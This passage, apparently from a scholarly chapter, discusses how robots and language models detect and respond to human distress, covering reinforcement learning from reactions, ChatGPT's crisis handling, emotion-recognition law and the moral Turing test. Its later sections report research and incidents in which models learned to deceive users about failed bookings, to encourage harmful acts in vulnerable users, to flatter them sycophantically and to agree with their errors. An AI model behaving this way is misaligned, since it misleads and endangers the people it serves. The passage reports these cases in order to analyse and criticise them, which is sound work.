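Errors in detection cause further problems. Suppose the woman doesn't mind the reminders, and accurate software would value her reaction at 0.4 each time. If the software mistakes her concentration for anger every other evening and reports −0.6, the stored value will drift towards the average, −0.1, and the robot will stop reminding her.

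The assumption of no later rewards matters most if the drug prevents seizures. Suppose that insisting upsets her but she takes the tablet, and that the robot values her being protected at 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, insisting now seems to be worth −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3. Over the same three evenings, the robot's estimate for insisting falls only to 0.38, 0.364 and 0.351, and it keeps insisting. The robot could not have learned from her face that protection is worth 1, because a seizure that doesn't happen produces no reaction. The four-part model does include relief at bad events that fail to occur, but a robot can be relieved that she had no seizure only if it already expected one, so someone has to tell it about seizures.

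### Finding out what the reaction was about

Three of the seven competences could correct what the robot learns. One of them, causal perception, should stop it from blaming the wrong action or person. Balkenius and colleagues draw on research showing that people readily see causes and intentions in simple movements. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of geometrical shapes moving around a rectangle, and nearly everyone described a social drama, with one shape chasing another. In a later experiment, people saw two animations in which a fireball harmed an object and chose the more serious action. A model based on physical factors such as force, distance and contact predicted their choices in 80% of trials. Such perceptions seem to follow strict visual rules, which engineers could program into a robot's vision system.

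This would help with the blow, where the cause is visible and the cry follows at once. It would mislead in the case of the tablet. The woman begins to cry when the robot holds out a cup, so a system that relies on movement and timing would identify the robot's action as the cause. The real cause is yesterday's faint, which happened in another room.

The second correction is to remember what happened, as well as how good or bad it was. The simplest version is a list of pairs *⟨aᵢ, oᵢ⟩*, each containing an action and its outcome. For example, the robot might store these:

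- Insist at eight: she cries and doesn't take the tablet.
- Ask what is wrong: she says that the tablet made her faint.
- Wait until ten: she takes the tablet calmly.
- Stop mentioning tablets: she is calm and takes nothing.

Q-learning stores only a number for each action, but the robot can use its list of actions and outcomes to predict what an action will do, or to find an action that produces a chosen outcome. Balkenius and colleagues call a system that does the latter an inverse model. They also mention a hypothesis from moral psychology that some of our responses to moral dilemmas come from quick learned reactions and others from working through the consequences.

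The list gives the robot more flexibility, but someone still has to decide which outcomes it should look for. If the goal is "she is calm", the last entry is as good as the third. A robot whose goal is "she takes the tablet calmly" will wait until ten, even though the second entry is a reason to call the nurse first. With a different goal, the same kind of list could help a robot flatter or frighten her into swallowing the tablet.

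For the third correction, the robot infers what the other person is trying to do. Balkenius and colleagues use a generative model, which produces the behaviour we should expect from someone with a given goal:

*B = G(s, φ)*

*B* is the behaviour, *s* is the observable situation and *φ* stands for hidden factors, including the goal. The robot looks for the *φ* that best explains what it saw. In one example, it watches someone move around near an object and compares the movements with those of a person who wants to approach, avoid or ignore it. If approaching fits best, the robot concludes that the person probably likes the object, so moving it closer would help. Even babies seem to make such inferences. In an experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, infants aged six and ten months saw a figure trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the infants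 strongly preferred the first.

The woman who pushes away her cup could be avoiding the tablet, the robot or the interruption. If she accepts a glass of water from the robot a minute later, the best explanation is that she was avoiding the tablet. But she might fear fainting, or she might have decided that she no longer wants treatment, and the robot should respond very differently in each case. Inferring her goal from her movements doesn't distinguish these reasons, because the difference lies in what she believes.

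Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge related limits. Their robot doesn't use language, so nobody can explain anything to it. It would have great difficulty learning why an upside-down flag outrages a community, since the offence depends on what the flag symbolises. Balkenius and colleagues also ask how good we are as models, since the robot would learn its values from the people around it. They accept that it would learn to do what its community thinks is right, which may differ from what is right.

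### Taking the other's place

A robot could also estimate how an event affects somebody by imagining itself in that position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built and tested a program of this kind, based loosely on the golden rule of treating others as we would like them to treat us. Its estimate of how good a situation is for itself comes from ordinary Q-learning, with a neural network in place of a table of values. The program then constructs an imaginary situation in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and uses the same network to estimate how good that would be. A second network learns to predict a weighted average of the two:

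*y_emp = β y + (1 − β) γ max Q(s_emp, a)*

Here *y* is the program's estimate for itself, *s_emp* is the swapped situation and *β* is the program's selfishness. Only the program's estimate for itself counts at *β* = 1, and only its estimate for the other counts at *β* = 0. For example, if it expects 0.8 for itself and a discounted value of −0.4 in the other's place, a selfishness of 0.5 gives the action a value of 0.2.

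The tests took place in two small simulated grid worlds. In one, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. Either could harm the other in a collision, depending on their positions, and the robot earned a point for every step it survived. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which also helped them survive, because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. In the other world, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever took it, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. The rewards were most equal when the robot gave its own interests and the human's the same weight.

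These results show that the method can work when the two agents resemble each other, but not that it is better than a rule. A robot with a programmed penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also harmed it less, so the method is useful mainly when designers can't list the harms in advance. Much of the apparent empathy was also hand-coded, because the program received the swapped situations ready-made, even when the cat was outside its field of view.

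A greater difficulty for a care robot is that the program assumes others value what it values. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall, but a cat won't. A robot that has never fainted or swallowed a tablet would learn nothing by imagining itself in the woman's place. The program also doesn't detect emotional reactions. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when something very bad has happened to it. If the robot treated the woman's tears as that signal, it could learn that it had imagined her situation wrongly.

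If its actions affect several people, the robot would also need a way to combine their interests. Averaging their estimated values would be a kind of utilitarianism, while using the lowest value would give priority to whoever is worst off. Designers have to choose the method themselves, because the learning algorithm needs it in order to learn.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* has the robot imagine the other's preferences, while *EMOTE* (2023) describes a program that infers them from behaviour. The program uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what rewards would explain the way somebody acts. It then trains on a "sympathetic reward", a weighted sum of its own reward and the one it has inferred for the other agent. In one simulated test world, the other agent can reach its goal only if the program presses a button to its own disadvantage. In another, the program can earn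 points by harming an agent that threatens it. Inferring preferences from behaviour avoids the assumption that everyone is alike, but it can go wrong with patients, because someone who takes a tablet every night out of fear of the nurse behaves much like someone who wants it.

### Learning from faces and brain signals

Some researchers have tested the central step in Balkenius and colleagues' proposal, learning from how people react. Their experiments concern task performance, not moral behaviour, but they give some idea of how much a machine can learn from a face. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on its score, which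 gave them a reason to care how it did. The researchers told the viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research, whereas participants in earlier studies had deliberately used facial expressions to teach the machine.

A neural network then learned to use the viewer's facial movements and head motion to predict which of the three events had just occurred. It didn't have to classify the viewer as angry or happy. This avoids the problem that the labels in most emotion datasets are raters' opinions, because the researchers knew exactly how much each event was worth to the viewer.

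People found the task hard. Six of the researchers watched recordings in which they couldn't tell what the three objects were, and tried to rank them by value. The researchers scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for a reversed ranking. With three objects, someone who gets two of the three pairs in the right order scores 0.33. The six averaged 0.21, and only one, who averaged 0.57, did significantly better than chance after the researchers allowed for the number of tests. The network also did significantly better than chance on recordings it hadn't trained on.

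In a live test with ten new viewers, the program updated its estimate of the rewards as it tracked their faces, and in nine cases it scored better than a taxi that moved at random. In seven cases, it ended by giving the highest probability to rewards that would lead to the best driving. Cui and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary, and a random driver is easy to beat. What the network had learned also transferred to a robot that sorted rubbish. When the researchers pooled the reactions of different viewers, the network's ranking of eight attempts agreed fairly well with the true one (τ = 0.70). But a care robot usually has only one patient to watch, so it can't average out her peculiarities by pooling her reactions with other people's.

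The conditions were also easier than those in a home, because the viewers sat in an isolated room and watched only the machine. The researchers still had to allow for people sometimes reacting late or in anticipation of an event. At home, the robot would also have to work out whether the woman is frowning at it, at her crossword or at a noise from upstairs. Cui and colleagues also warn that people who know a machine adapts to their reactions may exploit this. For example, someone in a hospital corridor could learn to scowl until the robot moved out of the way, even if it was carrying blood to an operating theatre.

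A more basic difficulty for moral learning is that the viewers wanted the taxi to do well because it earned them money. If it had earned 6 points for running over a pedestrian, some viewers might still have winced, but because the researchers labelled events by their points, the network would have learned to associate those winces with success. A face can reveal something about what a person wants, but a machine that learns only from her reactions will favour her when her interests conflict with someone else's.

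Newer work uses brain signals instead of facial reactions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned to move objects around obstacles, with decoded neural responses as its reward. It performed significantly better than an arm given sparse rewards (occasional feedback) and about as well as one given dense rewards (much more frequent feedback). *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) takes the same approach. Frequent feedback would speed up the care robot's learning, which took three unpleasant evenings in the example above. But it wouldn't help the robot find out what the woman was reacting to, and few patients would want to wear a brain sensor for tablet reminders.

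### Rules that take emotion as an input

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that even a robot that could predict everyone's reactions perfectly couldn't derive from them what it ought to do, because no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a moral conclusion. "People cry when someone hits them" doesn't imply "hitting is wrong" unless we add something like "it is wrong to cause distress without a good reason". Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users how to hold a conversation. When some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones.

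This applies to Balkenius and colleagues' robot too, although its moral premise is easy to overlook. The robot lowers the value of hitting because its designers chose to count another agent's distress as a negative reward. If they had made the reward positive, the same algorithm would have taught the robot to cause distress. So the design isn't entirely bottom-up, because the designers supplied its most important moral rule.

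Kim and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid in which people supply the ethical principles and machine learning does "none of the normative work". The principles concern respect for autonomy, the general good, and whether everyone could act in the same way. The machine's possible actions take the form of plans, such as "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". For each plan, the principles imply statements that must be true for the plan to be ethical, and machine learning helps establish whether they are true. Kim and colleagues express the method in formal logic to illustrate how principles and facts could fit together, but they don't defend the particular principles in detail.

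A detected emotional reaction can enter such a system as one of the facts. A designer might write the following rules for the care robot, with *p* as the estimated probability that the woman is distressed:

- If she refuses, don't try to make her take the tablet, whatever the value of *p*.
- If *p* is above 0.1, stop the reminder and ask what is wrong.
- If she reports a symptom, tell the nurse, whatever the value of *p*.
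- If the dose is essential and she still refuses, tell the nurse.

The first and third rules apply no matter how calm she looks, and the second can have a low threshold because asking a question does little harm. An engineer can test every combination of inputs before the robot enters anyone's home, and a nurse can read the rules and object to them. But the robot is still only operationally moral unless it can also interpret answers that its designers didn't expect.

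Facts and values are harder to separate than the proposal suggests. For example, a rater who thinks that old people complain too much will teach the robot to report a low *p*. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about training data, and they also cite evidence that professional ethicists have biases. But people with biases also choose the principles. A written principle is at least easier to criticise than a pattern in a network.

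In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen says that moral agency combines top-down and bottom-up processes, which often work on different timescales, and he expected moral machines to need both. We can ask some questions before we act, but we often have to return to them afterwards and hope to do better next time. A care robot could follow fixed rules during the evening and save its record of the refusal for a nurse to discuss with the woman the next day. Their conclusions could then change the robot's rules or the values it has learned. At the time, Allen thought engineers were a long way from building sophisticated hybrids of this kind.

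### Language models

If the woman says, "That pill made me faint", a large language model can use the explanation immediately, whereas Balkenius and colleagues' robot would need three bad evenings to revise a stored value. Unlike the robot, the model has also been trained on many examples of how people respond to refusals, illness and grief.

There is some evidence that these models can choose sensible actions. In the emotional intelligence tests described earlier, they did better than people at choosing an effective way to deal with a character's emotions. But the models didn't have to detect the emotion, carry out the action or respond to what happened next. Developers also often train such models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach the models to flatter users.

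A language model is hard to classify as top-down or bottom-up. Its developers can give it written principles, but how it applies them depends on what it has learned, and it may treat two similar patients differently for no reason anyone can find. A clinic could reduce this risk by putting ordinary software between the model and its tools. The model would interpret the patient's message and propose an action, and the software would block the rescheduling of any urgent appointment without a doctor's approval.

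With this check in place, the model could not have moved the dizzy patient's urgent appointment to the following week by itself. But the rule works only if someone has marked the appointment as urgent. If the appointment had been a routine check-up and the dizziness was new, the software would have allowed the change, and the patient's safety would have depended on whether the model asked how long she had been dizzy.

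## Responding to the person, and the danger of aiming at the reaction

A machine that suspects distress can ask a question. Asking the clinic's patient how long she had been dizzy would have taken a few seconds. The machine can also offer comfort, change what it was doing, keep to its decision and explain it, call a human, or do nothing. Because it may have misread the person, it has to consider what problems each response would cause if she were fine, as well as how it would help if she were distressed.

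### Choosing a response to an uncertain sign

In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, Díaz and Blatter start from the widely held view that people who express an emotion also make an appeal to whoever sees it. Someone who cries is asking for support, and someone who shouts is telling others to back off. But the appeal alone is not a reason to do what it asks. A child who throws a tantrum because she can't have sweets for dinner is really angry, but her parents still shouldn't give her the sweets. And it is wise to back away from a shouting man even if he is only pretending to be furious, because people who shout are more likely to attack. Díaz and Blatter conclude that the right response depends on what tends to accompany the expression, such as a readiness to attack, and not on whether the feeling is genuine. They mainly discuss how people should respond to robots that express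 emotions, but the point also applies to a robot that sees a person cry. The robot should respond to the need her tears may indicate, which is not always what she is asking for.

Asking the person how she feels is a good response when the machine detects only a weak sign of distress. But if it asks "Are you all right?" every time she sighs, she will soon say yes without thinking. Asking is also too slow if she is on the floor and struggling to breathe.

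The robot can comfort someone without knowing what is wrong. But if kind words calm the woman before she has mentioned that she fainted yesterday, the robot may take her calm as a sign that the problem is over.

Changing course makes sense when the robot has probably caused the distress and can easily reverse the change. Putting off a vitamin pill for half an hour does no harm, even if the woman was only crying at a film.

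Sometimes the distress is real and the decision is still right, as when she pleads for a second sleeping pill. The robot should keep to the decision and explain it, for example by saying that she had one at nine and another could make her fall in the night. The explanation gives her something to dispute. If she replies that she dropped the nine o'clock pill down the sink, the robot has a reason to check and perhaps to call the nurse.

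Calling a human is appropriate when the possible harm is serious and the machine can't deal with it alone. A call takes somebody's time and reveals information about the person, and most alarms about rare emergencies are false, so the first human to respond should usually be someone who can talk to the person. The machine can also choose to do nothing for a while, as a good robot would if a woman looking through her wedding photographs had asked for some peace, and check on her later.

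Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, counts a chatbot that recognises a mental crisis and offers help as a basic functional moral agent. She adds that it would lose this status if humanity died out, because nobody would be left to interpret its messages as help. Her standard is so low that a chatbot could meet it by printing a helpline number whenever somebody typed "suicide", even if that person was a student writing an essay on *Hamlet*.

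### How ChatGPT responds to distress

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT now uses most of these responses. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switches models message by message, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. A user who doesn't ask may therefore notice a change of manner without learning that the software has classified her message as emotional.

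In October OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors on an update that trained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. The table gives the main figures from the report, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Area | Users showing signs in a given week | Fall in undesired responses in live use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Desired responses on difficult tests, before and after |
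|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

The percentages are small, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in the spring of 2025, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. It also accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

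The three measures of improvement use different comparisons. For live use, OpenAI compared the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones, including GPT-4o. The tests in the last column contain over 1,000 conversations for each area. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a typical user would see far fewer failures than the remaining 3% to 9%.

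These are large improvements, but OpenAI defined the desired responses, designed the tests and reported the results itself. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% can't mean that 97% of the responses would satisfy any given psychiatrist. More importantly, all the figures measure what the model wrote, not whether the people who read it were safer a week later.

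OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative as a trusted contact, who has to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact first. Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to have done within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, without a transcript.

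This sequence handles false alarms sensibly, since a person checks the machine's reading before anyone else hears of it. But an hour is a long time in an acute crisis, so ChatGPT still has to direct people to helplines and emergency services. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the contact finds that something was wrong.

### How people receive empathy from a machine

People tend to rate a language model's comforting messages highly. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 participants, who read descriptions of good and bad experiences along with pairs of replies, one by GPT-4 and one by a human. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies were the AI's and when the human replies came from crisis-line volunteers. However,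 the volunteers normally help people by telephone, where they can hear how someone sounds and adjust what they say. The participants were also judging comfort meant for somebody else.

Recipients have given similar ratings. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after reading a language model's reply (average rating 5.43) than after reading one from a human expert (4.15) or a non-expert (4.39). They also felt better able to cope after the model's reply (5.45) than after the expert's (3.83) or the non-expert's (3.96). The experts did no better than the non-experts on coping, which suggests that expertise makes little difference in a single written message.

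*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) cites a review by Ong and colleagues, who found that people rate AI-written empathy more highly but mark it down once they learn that an AI wrote or helped write it. The paper treats these as two separate judgements, one of the response and one of its source.

The size of this penalty is disputed. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, collected 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by GPT-4 and half by people. They told some participants that a human had written the advice and others that an AI had, regardless of who wrote it. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 out of 5 for quality and the human advice 3.58. GPT-4 also scored higher for seeming to detect the friend's emotional state, but not for seeming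 to have had similar feelings. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, but the effect of the labels across all the texts was not significant at the researchers' threshold.

This experiment probably understates the penalty in ordinary life. The researchers selected the texts that sounded most human, and they excluded 288 of the 931 people they recruited because those people couldn't recall their instructions. Someone who has chosen to confide in a chatbot can't so easily overlook that it is a machine.

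In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Participants then chose whether to draw a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were true. They chose the human deck more often, but rated the AI's replies as better and as more effective at making them feel heard. Since they rated only replies from the deck they had picked, some of the difference in ratings may come from people choosing the AI when they were in a mood to accept it. A fourth study asked participants about their own experiences.

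Interviews suggest why people might prefer a human even when the human's words are worse. Nearly all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described the chatbots' empathy as programmed, and most thought it lacked resonance and caring. One said that you "kind of get to fake yourself into believing" the empathy is real, because that is more comforting.

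A machine that comforts people should say what it is and make a human easy to reach. Comfort seems to work slightly better when people think it comes from a human, but Wenger and colleagues' participants cared who was answering them, and disguising the machine would take away their choice of who answers. An earlier experiment that Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe suggests that honesty needn't make comfort much less effective. With accurate labels, people felt about equally heard by an AI and by a human.

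All these ratings record how people reacted to a message. In the break-up study, for instance, nobody knew whether the advice would have saved a relationship or prolonged a miserable one.

### When the reaction becomes the goal

A system rewarded for good reactions learns to do whatever produces them, whether or not the person is better off. The care robot that stopped mentioning the woman's tablets because this kept her calm is a simple case. A language model can please people in far more ways, some of them more harmful than saying nothing.

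Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios before training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. These users rewarded encouragement, and after a few rounds of training the model encouraged them.

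Few real patients would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users doing so. The descriptions of these users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. Moral sensitivity therefore isn't enough to make a machine safe. A good therapist and a swindler both need to notice who is easily led, and the training rewarded the model for exploiting those users.

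The obvious countermeasures only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. This hardly reduced the harm in the therapy scenario but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training on the rest. This helped in several scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This is harder to detect, because a considerate assistant might say the same thing.

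The users in these experiments were programs, and the researchers designed the programs' ratings to be exploitable. The results show what such training can do, but not how often it happens in products.

A milder case soon occurred in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Because OpenAI combined the changes, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

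Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and the company gave more weight to the trial. The trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it measured whether people liked the model, which the new reward also encouraged. A useful check has to measure something that the training didn't reward. OpenAI's release process had no such test for sycophancy. The company promised to add one, to let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics looked good, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also said it would change its training and its standing instructions to the model.

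Builders can make reactions harder to exploit by asking for them later. A user who enjoys being told to quit her job may think differently after a month. In the booking scenario, though, delay wouldn't help until the user reached the airport, because she couldn't see what the model had done. Somebody with access to the record of the model's actions has to check what it did. In the care robot's case, the nurse should compare the woman's cheerful evenings with the number of tablets left in the dispenser.

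### Warm models make more mistakes

A model can also learn to please people without any rewards from users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that they took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style while trying to keep its content.

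They then asked the models questions with checkable answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistakes. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

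To test whether any retraining would have had this effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. With one exception, the warm models still did well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

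Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the human habit of softening the truth to spare someone's feelings. People do this often, so warm language tends to come with agreement in the texts that models learn from. If so, a model that a clinic trained to be kind would give its worst answers to the patients who most needed kindness. For example, it might agree with a sad patient who wrongly believed that she could stop her tablets at once.

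But their training rewarded only the style, and a developer could train for warmth and accuracy together. OpenAI's October update includes a sample reply that is both warm and accurate, to a user who is terrified that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply takes his fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people he could talk to. OpenAI's test results suggest that models can learn to reply this way more often, although no outside group produced those results.

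### Depending on the machine

Comfort can harm people even when every message is accurate. Festor and colleagues cite surveys in which a third of people in the United Kingdom had used AI for emotional support and 52% of American teenagers regularly used it as a conversation partner. This is probably harmless for many of them, and for someone awake late at night, AI may be the only company available. OpenAI worries about users who become attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being.

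Its remedy is to train the model to encourage contact with other people. In another sample reply, the model tells a user who says she prefers talking to AIs that it is there to add to what people give her, not to replace them. It then asks what makes these conversations easier than talking to people. The question might help her understand what she is avoiding, but it also keeps her talking to the model.

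A single reply can't show which effect is stronger. For the woman with the care robot, a better measure would be whether she still calls her sister. A company that judges its product by how much people use it wouldn't see a drop in those calls as a problem, even if it noticed. OpenAI looked at usage, among other things, in its trial of the flattering update.

### Laws on reading emotions

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use software to score call-centre workers' moods from their voices. Consent would not protect employees well, since few feel free to refuse. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it probably doesn't cover the clinic's model, which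 reads only typed messages. Where the Act allows emotion recognition, it generally requires whoever uses the system to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

The care robot is a harder case because the patient's home, where the ban doesn't apply to her, is also the visiting nurse's workplace. A robot that watches the patient's face will see the nurse's too. The maker could argue that the robot reads the patient's expressions for medical reasons, but would struggle to say the same about the nurse's, so the robot should ignore the nurse's expressions.

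In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The draft told providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. Under such a rule, a provider could be at fault for not reading its users' emotions, even though European employers are forbidden to read their workers' emotions. The two approaches can be reconciled because they address different risks. An employer can use what it learns against a worker, whereas a companion service can go on profiting from users while ignoring their distress.

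### Can a machine notice distress without monitoring people?

A nurse who sees that a patient has been crying isn't spying on her, but she would be if she recorded every time the patient cried and sent the list to the patient's daughter. The difference is mostly what the nurse keeps and whom she tells. A machine can respect the same difference up to a point, by analysing each image on the device, deleting it at once and telling nobody unless the danger is serious. But it still has to watch or listen all the time, and the patient has to trust that it deletes what it sees.

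The conflict is sharpest for trouble that builds slowly, because noticing it requires memory. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the system can use in later conversations. A question that looks innocent by itself may look different if the user was in despair the day before. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

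OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. They scored 4.93 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy on a five-point scale, and a mistake in a note can carry over into the user's next conversation. OpenAI presents Trusted Contact as opt-in, but doesn't mention asking users before it creates a note. It is also more open about when a person gets involved in Trusted Contact than it is with the notes. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT tells users when it flags a conversation for human review, and nobody reviews a conversation under the scheme without that notice.

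Privacy can also help a machine notice distress. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite evidence that people disclose more to chatbots, perhaps because they don't expect a machine to judge them. If users come to believe that any sad remark may reach a stranger, some will stop making such remarks, perhaps starting with those who have the most to hide. The system will then have less evidence of distress.

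The woman and her care robot could settle much of this before anything goes wrong. She could decide what it may watch for, what it may remember overnight and whom it may call. If she refuses all of it and then collapses in front of the robot, it should still call an ambulance, as any visitor would. But without a memory of earlier weeks, it won't notice that she has been gradually eating less since the spring. She is entitled to take that risk as long as she understands it.

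## Testing whether a machine is morally responsive

A robot that asks a crying patient what is wrong may be responding to her distress, or it may be scheduled to ask every patient that question at eight o'clock. Some tests of moral responsiveness require only that a machine talk about morality as a person would. The most demanding tests check whether its decisions depend on the morally relevant facts.

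### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested treating a computer as intelligent if people who exchanged written messages with it couldn't tell it from a human. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version limited to conversations about morality. The machine passes if questioners do no better than chance at identifying it. Nobody has to decide first which ethical theory is correct, because the questioners only compare the machine with a person.

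Allen, Varner and Zinser doubted this test because it rewards a machine for explaining moral judgements, though many good people explain theirs badly. A machine could also fail by behaving better than a human, since questioners might then recognise it. They therefore considered a comparative version, in which judges read descriptions of what a human and a machine did and say whether one acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't pick it as less moral significantly more often than the human.

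Even that standard may be too lenient. DeBaets (2014) explains in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* that people often act immorally, and that we might not accept the same conduct from machines, which engineers can program never to act out of greed, lust or revenge. Robots also don't get tired, so the conduct of a nurse at the end of a double shift is a poor standard for them.

The result also depends on whether the machine may lie. If a questioner asks the machine what it most regrets doing to its mother, an honest answer will reveal that it is a machine, while one that invents a touching memory may pass because it deceives people well.

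In *The Functional Morality of Robots*, Johansson (2010) draws a much stronger conclusion from the test, that we should hold a robot morally responsible for its actions if it passes. She thinks we should judge robots by the same criteria we use for people. To decide whether a person is a moral agent, we look at how they behave and listen to their reasons to find out whether they understood the situation. Johansson argues that we can't exclude robots on the grounds that they only manipulate symbols without grasping what they mean, because we can't determine who really grasps the meaning of a moral situation.

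Two imaginary cases support her view. In one, someone transfers a human mind into a computer, and in the other, we meet aliens who turn out to be robots. If we held the person responsible before the transfer, or the aliens before we learned what they were made of, the material alone seems a poor reason to stop.

But responsibility may depend on an agent's history, which no conversation reveals. The philosopher Alfred Mele holds that autonomy depends partly on that history. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) uses his account to argue that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires and still not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of autonomy. Johansson's first case doesn't answer this objection, since the transferred mind has a human history. The aliens are harder to dismiss, though we might want to know who built them before holding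 them responsible.

There is also a practical reason to resist her conclusion. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build ethical machines, say they are glad that such machines lack the qualities needed for responsibility. They want the people who designed and built a machine to take the blame for its unethical behaviour.

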